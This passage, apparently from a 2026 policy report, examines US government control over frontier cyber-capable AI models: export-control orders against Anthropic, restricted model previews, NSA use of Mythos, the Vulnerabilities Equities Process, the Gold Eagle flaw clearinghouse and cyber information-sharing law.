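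Nobody has published a measure of the damage. Using the starting figures from the earlier timing formula (100 patches a month and a 30% chance that attackers find the same flaw), half a month without any patching would leave 15 more flaws exposed. The real effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so they could have continued repairs during a short break in searching. The loss would be greater for a defender in the middle of an investigation that older models could not complete.

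The uncertainty may have done more lasting harm than the two weeks without access. A security team that builds its routines around one model now has to plan for the government to withdraw it at short notice.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

American export rules developed mainly around items that can be transferred, such as machines, chips, blueprints and source code. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier AI model.

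Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cover all foreign nationals everywhere.

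The letter's legal citations fit its scope poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but barred people from all foreign countries. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if the government may control the models, it still has to show that answering a user's prompt exports something. Rozenshtein considers two possibilities, the model's weights and its answers. The weights are easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so a rule about them would affect some of its foreign employees and hardly any customers. Some answers might also count, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions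 for a cyberattack could fit that definition. But most answers have nothing to do with attacks, so banning all of them makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate out the dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The vote suggests that House members thought existing law did not cover such use.

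The *Harvard Law Review* essay makes a similar argument from the department's rules. Under a 2016 rule, technology counts as released only when someone actually learns what it contains, not when they merely could. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs.

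Rozenshtein considers the directive's legal basis plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The government's legal position is strongest for restricting model weights and weakest for restricting access by ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and claimed "existential" harm to its business. Its developers in Canada were among the foreign nationals the order covered. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud.

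Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the question. The government can therefore try the same legal theory again, and a company that wants to challenge it will have to keep a lawsuit going longer than the ban lasts. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying that until clear rules exist, every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

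### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on 26 June it announced a limited preview instead. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Sol was OpenAI's strongest cyber model at the time, though below the company's "Critical" threshold. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

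*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts the first group at roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI had not named. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government. But it told Roytburg and Nolan, for *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), that it submitted names and the government gave feedback. They also report that customers needed clearance before they could use the model.

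OpenAI complied but objected to the procedure. It did not want this to become "the long-term default", saying that it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It described the preview as a short-term step that offered the strongest path to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable process. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI opened the model to the public the next day, after a 13-day preview.

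Criticism came from both parties. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, complained that officials were choosing users company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he said of Trump's pro-innovation strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

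### Who decides after June?

CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter when it reported on 17 July that the administration was now choosing who could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). iFeng's Chinese summary of the report, *美媒：特朗普政府加强AI模型发布管控，科技巨头话语权遭削弱* (2026), includes a fuller version of the White House's denial, in which an official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

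That denial does not fit the events of June, when Lutnick's annex determined who could have Mythos 5 and officials cleared Sol's first customers. It may be formally accurate for later releases. If a company proposes a list of names, hears objections and then removes some of the names, it still makes the final decision. But an outsider who sees only the finished list cannot tell how freely the company made it.

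The June directive did not strictly contradict the executive order, because the order's disclaimer of licensing covers only its section on early access, not export law. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) nonetheless concluded that the administration had created the licensing regime it had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the directive implicitly threatens every developer that considers refusing a request. OpenAI's agreement two weeks later is consistent with that argument, but the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear of similar treatment.

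The threat is only part of the problem for a voluntary framework. Anthropic had worked with the US government and AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it still received the order. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would collaborate if it believed that the government's tests were inaccurate and that officials still acted so aggressively. A company may still prefer to take part, since officials who know a model well may be less likely to panic over one report about it. But the framework promises free choice only about joining. When officials asked Anthropic to take its models down and it did not do so within 90 minutes, a legal order followed, about four hours after the first call.

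## How do security agencies get the models, and what do they use them for?

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown of 12 June. The agency had been using Anthropic's models since at least April, even though it belongs to the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company. CISA, which helps hospitals and power companies defend themselves, did not get full access to the first of those models until June. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it sometimes has a reason to leave a flaw unpatched.

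### Which agencies got access, and when

Twelve days after Project Glasswing began, Axios reported that the NSA was among the members Anthropic had not named. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were using Mythos Preview too. In May, Business Today (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Pentagon was using the model to find and patch flaws across government systems.

CISA had received only a briefing from Anthropic by late April, and Axios could not determine whether turmoil at the agency was the reason. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Politics may also have been a reason, since President Trump had told all agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. In April the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was still negotiating wider access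 for civilian agencies.

*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that on 10 June, technology leaders at the agencies were still waiting for clear White House directions on how to get and use Mythos. A week later, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had had full access for about a week but still had no clear guidance. An unnamed insider told CPO Magazine that one of CISA's teams has since used Mythos to scan government code and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. CISA advises infrastructure operators on which flaws to fix first, and for two months it did this without having used the model they were worried about.

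Agencies can also buy a model once it is public. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to them in August through FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), about a month after the public release.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

Almost everything known about the NSA's use comes from unnamed officials. In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising the story, cautioned that nobody had confirmed any use in offensive missions. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times*'s sources expected the model to help with "infiltrating the networks of nations such as China or Iran". Semafor wrote that the NSA was apparently already using Mythos for offensive purposes.

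Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes a later *New York Times* report on how the NSA was using Mythos. Current and former officials said the agency was using it experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network is an early step in espionage, but these accounts don't establish that the NSA has used Mythos to break into one.

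Even so, this work goes beyond the defensive purpose Anthropic announced for Project Glasswing. It does not obviously cross either of the limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon, which concern mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Mythos has also been used in a controlled test on classified systems. It found weaknesses quickly, according to The Next Web (2026), but Anthropic has not disclosed what they were. Senator Mark Warner cited the test as a reason to make pre-release evaluation mandatory.

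The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He didn't say which models the agency already had, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or having a model test classified networks. The difference matters for oversight because a developer would probably see much less of what happens inside a government environment than on its own service.

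Kosiba also promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Such checks guard against illegal surveillance, but they don't settle what the agency should do with a flaw it has found lawfully.

### Memorandum 11

Executive Order 14409 invites companies to offer their models to the government. On 5 June, three days after signing it, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the security agencies to obtain models. The agencies must work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. They must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operate within the law.

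According to Defense One, the memorandum calls for "deep, proactive partnerships" with companies and access without delay, and encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The shutdown a week later showed why that advice was sensible. Kosiba's wish for "all the models" is consistent with the memorandum, and having several suppliers would also make it easier to manage without Anthropic.

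### The blacklist

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in contract talks early in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic would not give up its two limits. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he also gave Anthropic six months to hand its work to another provider.

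The NSA's use of Mythos may have been allowed under these rules. According to GMT8 Press (2026), a Pentagon memo from March let units apply for exemptions beyond the six months if a critical mission had no workable alternative, and Defense One reports that the NSA obtained "carveouts". But it was awkward for the government's lawyers, who were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security while the military was adopting the company's newest one.

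Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts have since disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and found that its continued efforts to work with the company were inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

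On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

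For now the second designation stands, so the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Not all officials seem to want that. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

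### Fix the flaw or use it?

Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find a zero-day in a router that American hospitals and a foreign ministry both use. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the hospitals become safer once they install the patch, but the NSA loses a way into the ministry. If it stays silent, it can read the ministry's traffic until somebody else finds the flaw, and that person may attack the hospitals.

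The best-known example of this risk is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA used for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it relied on. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

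Secrecy is safest when other people are unlikely to find the same flaw. In 2017, RAND researchers studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find only 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. AI has probably raised that figure, perhaps by a lot, given how many duplicate reports maintainers now receive.

Wider access to the models therefore strengthens the case for disclosing flaws. It also gives the NSA a reason to use the flaws it finds quickly, before other users of the model find them too.

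### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" here means agencies' competing interests. The charter's default is to disclose a flaw unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

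An agency that finds a qualifying flaw submits it to a secretariat, which alerts the other agencies. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies then weigh how widely the product is used, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is to American intelligence. If they can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The representatives reconsider each withheld flaw every year.

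The NSA runs the secretariat, although civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security have seats on the board. Outsiders can check very little of this. In its first published figures, for the 2023 fiscal year, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept.

The charter predates models like Mythos, but its definitions at least partly establish how it applies to them. A flaw can enter the process only if the government has newly discovered it and it is not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it.

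| How the flaw comes to light | Does the process apply? |
|---|---|
| NSA staff find it with a company's model | Yes; the choice of tool makes no difference |
| A company finds it and reports it to the maintainer | No, because the maintainer already knows |
| Government staff find it while testing an unreleased model | Apparently yes, but an agreement with the developer may restrict disclosure |
| A model finds a badly configured system | No; the charter excludes poor configuration |

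The second row leaves a gap. Once a maintainer knows about a flaw, the board has nothing to decide, but the flaw stays usable until a patch reaches users, which can take months. An agency that learns of the flaw during that time could exploit it without the board's review. This matters more now that companies have agreed to share findings with the government's new clearinghouse, which the NSA helps to run. Nobody has published evidence of such misuse, but a company might reasonably want a written promise against it before handing over a list of unpatched flaws.

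Confidentiality terms could keep flaws found in pre-release testing from being disclosed. Under the charter, agreements with private companies can limit what the government discloses, and Executive Order 14409 requires terms that protect a developer's confidential information. A sensible agreement would protect that information and still have any flaw in other people's software reported to the software's maintainer. The testing framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it does this.

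The number of flaws could also overwhelm the process. A board that weighs them one at a time can handle a few dozen a year, but perhaps not the hundreds that a model might find in a month. The government could send most flaws straight to maintainers and have the board review only the few that an agency asks to keep. If it let a backlog grow instead, the delay would keep maintainers from learning about flaws the board had not yet reviewed.

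### Should the NSA test the models?

The NSA is well qualified to test these models. Its staff carry out the kind of attack the tests are meant to detect, so they should recognise partial progress that a less experienced tester would miss. They also know from classified intelligence what foreign hackers can already do, which helps them judge whether a new model would add much. The agency can also try a model against secret networks that few civilian testers could enter.

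The NSA director decides which models qualify for early government access, and the agency can benefit from those decisions. For up to 30 days, it may have a model that the makers of browsers and routers don't have. Any flaw it keeps from that period will probably stop being useful soon after those companies start running the same model on their own code. An agency that wanted to keep using such flaws would therefore prefer the partners to start late, or the maker of a useful target to be left off the list. There is no public evidence that the NSA has tried to influence either choice, but the selection is also secret, so a company that was left off could not rule it out.

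CAISI, in the Commerce Department, does not have this conflict because it has no spying mission. It can also test in classified facilities, which weakens the argument that only the NSA can do the work. It has published results, though perhaps not freely. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following month, so any such order either did not cover all publications or did not last long.

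CISA knows the infrastructure operators best, but it is in a weak position to take on more work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes the cuts to the agency partly to Trump's anger at a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA told staff in May that it planned to hire again. But in November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

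These weaknesses come from a lack of money and political support, which a government can restore, whereas the NSA's conflict comes from having two missions. The two agencies could divide the work, with the NSA designing the classified tests and sharing what it knows about foreign hackers. CAISI would run the tests, record any flaws found in other people's software and be required to report them to maintainers. If the NSA wanted to keep one of those flaws, it would have to make its case to the equities board, and a civilian agency would already have the details.

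## How is information about flaws and threats shared?

Companies and governments share three kinds of information about cyber-capable models: the flaws that models find, signs that attackers are using models, and what new models can do. Since July 2026, the US government has run a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for reports of flaws. The other two kinds are shared through industry groups, published reports and private talks with officials.

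| Information | Who usually has it first | Who needs it | Danger of sharing it widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by models | AI companies, security researchers, software makers | The maintainer, then everyone who uses the software | Attackers exploit the flaw before a patch exists |
| Signs of attackers using models | AI companies that monitor accounts, and victims | Other AI companies, likely targets, police | Attackers learn what gave them away |
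| What a new model can do | The developer and government testers | Anyone deciding how quickly to patch | Attackers learn which model to steal or imitate |

### Who runs Gold Eagle?

Section 2(d) of the White House order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. The administration announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon, and officials plan to use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

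The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute does much of the daily work. It has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In 2020 it replaced its email-based process with a web platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CISA also uses for its own disclosure programme.

The institute is a federally funded research centre, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. That should make companies more willing to trust it with secrets. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that such a centre must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, in this case the Pentagon. The Pentagon includes the NSA, which sometimes prefers exploiting a flaw to having it fixed, so companies may want to know who can read their reports.

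Several experts think the Treasury is the wrong agency to lead. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which partly explains the choice. But Katie Moussouris of Luta Security objects that the Treasury has no experience of coordinating disclosure and no relationships with the people who do it. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security company Corridor, would rather restaff CISA, to which Congress gave the job. Both spoke to Cybersecurity Dive for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). CERT/CC's experience partly addresses Moussouris's objection, at least for the handling of individual reports. Stamos's concern remains, because CISA still has to get advice to the companies that run power grids and hospitals, with far fewer staff than before.

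### How a report moves through the system

K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle and VINCE as two platforms, with Gold Eagle taking in AI-generated reports in bulk and passing selected ones to VINCE. Cybersecurity Dive's launch coverage instead described VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle and the place where anyone could report a flaw. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August supports the K&L Gates account, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle first sorts the reports and removes duplicates, and a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE. Someone with an ordinary report can still submit it directly to VINCE, in some cases anonymously.

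**Validation.** At the launch, a senior White House official said engineers from industry and government would work together to rank and fix flaws once someone had confirmed them. The government has not explained who confirms them or how. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is "a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

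CERT/CC and CISA already prioritize flaws using a shared method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a series of questions about each flaw, such as whether anyone is already exploiting it and how much harm an attack could do. The answers lead to a decision, such as monitoring the flaw or acting on it at once, rather than a score. The government has not confirmed that Gold Eagle prioritizes reports in the same way.

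A national ranking can only be a starting point. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A flaw in a payment system might be the bank's top priority but one of the hospital's lowest. The clearinghouse can still tell all of them things they couldn't easily learn alone, such as that a foreign intelligence service has begun to exploit a particular flaw.

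**Avoiding duplicate searches.** If three companies plan to scan the same web server software, Gold Eagle could ask two of them to scan something else. This can work only among participants. Independent researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers, so Moussouris expects a modest benefit, mainly less wasted computing and better coordination between government agencies.

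Some duplication is also useful. Two models may find different flaws in the same code. If two honest finders report the same flaw, an attacker is more likely to have found it too, so Gold Eagle should count duplicate reports, not just delete them, and raise the flaw's priority.

### From an AI company to a rural hospital

Suppose an AI company's model finds a flaw in an open-source library that opens medical images. A manufacturer has built the library into its X-ray viewer, and a small rural hospital uses the viewer.

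1. The company's staff reproduce the flaw and submit a report to Gold Eagle, which checks whether anyone has already reported it.
2. Reviewers confirm the flaw and rank it as urgent, because an attacker could exploit it by sending the hospital a booby-trapped image.
3. The report opens a case in VINCE. CERT/CC contacts the library's maintainer and the manufacturers it knows to be using the library.
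4. The maintainer writes a patch. The hospital is still exposed, because the manufacturer has to add the patch to its viewer, test it and release an update.
5. The maintainer and the manufacturers publish on an agreed date, and the flaw gets a CVE number. CISA can then send out an alert with advice for hospitals.
6. The hospital's IT contractor finds an hour when doctors can do without the viewer, and installs the update. Until then, the contractor can block images from outside the hospital.

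Gold Eagle could save the most time in steps 3 and 5. Few companies document the open-source code inside their products, so a maintainer often doesn't know who needs the patch. After attackers exploited Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop. Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing this kind of information could "level the playing field" for small operators.

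The clearinghouse can do little about the delays in steps 4 and 6, which depend on a maintainer's spare time, a manufacturer's testing and a hospital's budget. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the government has not said what commitments, if any, software makers and infrastructure operators would make to write or install patches.

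It is also unclear when the hospital would hear about the flaw. If it learned at step 3, it could block outside images weeks earlier. But a warning sent to thousands of hospitals before a patch exists would probably leak. A reasonable compromise would be to tell hospitals early how to protect themselves without describing the flaw in enough detail for an attacker to find it.

### What has Gold Eagle done so far?

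The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws from several industries. Its statement gave no figures, and neither did CISA's August fact sheet, as summarised by Jamison. Without counts of reports received, duplicates removed and patches installed, outsiders can't tell whether Gold Eagle speeds up repairs. Moussouris urged the government to measure patching times before and after the launch so that people could tell whether it had helped.

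**Membership.** The administration credited "open-source software partners" and infrastructure companies at the launch but did not name them. Anthropic has said it will take part.

**Funding.** According to its launch statement, Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources". Moussouris says CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Other public sources of information are shrinking. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says that CISA now sends fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology now gives extra detail on only some catalogued flaws. He blames both changes on a lack of staff and money.

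**Secrecy.** Mayer Brown lists several unanswered questions, including how long findings stay within the programme and whether a software maker may tell its own customers about them. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle also has private counterparts. The Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, coordinates disclosure for open-source projects. Chainguard's Athena does similar work with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase, while IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Stamos thinks these efforts make a government clearinghouse unnecessary. Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs Athena, expects most finders to report to the software's maintainer first and to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needs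 national coordination. That seems the more sensible role for it, because the government knows more than Chainguard about which industries foreign hackers are targeting but has no obvious advantage in handling routine bug reports.

### Is a central store too tempting a target?

A database of unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot".

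Recent government security failures make this worry reasonable. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, in late November, and that the CIA and FBI have also had recent breaches. Moussouris adds that keys to some of CISA's cloud accounts were in a public code repository for six months. None of these incidents is known to have exposed Gold Eagle's data, and the Software Engineering Institute, not the Treasury, operates VINCE.

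The number of usable flaws a thief could steal from the clearinghouse depends on how many reports arrive and how long each flaw stays unpatched, so slow patching also makes the clearinghouse more dangerous. As a hypothetical example, if Gold Eagle received 500 valid reports a month and each flaw took two months to patch, it would hold about 1,000 usable flaws at any time. If patching took two weeks, it would hold about 250.

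Anthropic, OpenAI and the private coordination groups all have their own large collections of unpatched flaws. Gold Eagle adds another copy, which may combine findings from many companies. The government could reduce the danger by leaving working exploits with whoever built them, showing each participant only the flaws in software it makes or uses, and deleting the details once most users have the patch. It has not said whether Gold Eagle does any of this.

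### What protects a company that reports?

Companies that share information with Gold Eagle rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA but is a separate thing. It offers several protections to a company that meets its conditions:

- Nobody can sue the company for having shared the information.
- The government doesn't have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act.
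- Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- The company doesn't lose legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, by sharing.
- Regulators face limits on using the information against the company.

The last protection matters to banks because the Treasury also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many banks. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that sharing information about flaws with Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

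K&L Gates cautions that a company may have to use an official channel to qualify for these protections, and that a report sent through a university's platform may not count as sharing with the federal government. According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the liability protection covers sharing threat information, monitoring networks and deploying defensive measures. That list does not include failing to act, so if a bank reports a flaw in its own systems, leaves it unpatched for a year and then loses customers' data, the customers could still sue.

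Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies need clearer protection, especially when they report a flaw that has no fix. He pointed to SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief over what they had told investors about the company's security. The commission dropped the case in 2025, but security chiefs had learned from it that they could be personally sued.

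A company's legal risk depends on whose flaw it reports. An AI company that finds a bug in someone else's open-source library takes little risk by reporting it. A software maker that reports a flaw in its own product takes more, and a bank that reports a weakness in its own network probably takes the most. Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software, so much of its work can rely on fairly low-risk reports. But it may learn little about organisations' faulty set-ups, which cause many break-ins.

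Independent researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or prosecutions under state law, and any administration can change it.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

In early December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on the 11th. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with further brief lapses. The latest extension moved the deadline from 30 September 2026 to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. A House bill introduced on 8 December would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026), *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

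The administration and members of both parties support a long renewal of the Act. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which has little to do with software flaws. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, to lead the committee next year.

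At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior official told reporters that without the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Daniel, however, has not seen much change in sharing since the long-term law expired, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would still be a problem for Gold Eagle, which needs new participants. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests, as a fallback, that contracts between the government and participants could provide some protection. Such contracts can promise confidentiality, but outsiders could still sue.

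### Signs of attackers using models

When a criminal uses an AI model in an attack, the AI company can see the requests to its model and the victim can see the intrusion, so each has information the other lacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days closing accounts and warning victims. These private warnings came soon enough to help the victims, and the public report two months later showed other defenders how the attackers worked.

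OpenAI also publishes reports on misuse of its models. Each company chooses what to include in its reports and when to publish them. Under the commitments that ended the June export controls, Anthropic must share its threat reports with the government before publication, which gives officials some time to warn other likely targets.

Developers also need to warn each other, because an attacker who loses an account with one company can open one with another. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The members are competitors, so the 2015 Act's antitrust protection matters to them too. Their exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell how much they share. Members can't share much about how people use open-weight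 models, because developers can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

Banks, hospitals and other operators get many of their warnings from information sharing and analysis centres, membership bodies that each serve one industry. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI. Whether AI needs its own centre depends partly on how new the threats are. Daniel told CyberScoop that AI-written phishing may be "still phishing", in which case the existing channels would work. But he wants Congress to add AI terms to the 2015 Act, such as terms covering attempts to copy a model through distillation. AI developers would have more use for reports of those attempts than a hospital centre would.

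### What a new model can do

Defenders can benefit from knowing how capable a model is without knowing its secrets. If a bank learns that a new model can turn a published patch into an exploit within minutes, it has a reason to install patches in days rather than weeks. New York's Department of Financial Services has already advised the companies it regulates to consider whether they should find and fix flaws faster because of frontier models, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

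In Britain, AISI publishes many of its test results, and the NCSC can turn them into advice. The American framework for covered frontier models is more closed, and the order doesn't mention sharing the government's assessments with hospitals or banks. In early August, as officials were showing companies the framework, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the two sides were working on secret safety measures. Technology companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

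Officials have good reason to keep some test details secret, but a general warning about a new model's abilities would give attackers little help, since they can test the model themselves once it is on sale.

### Must developers report incidents?

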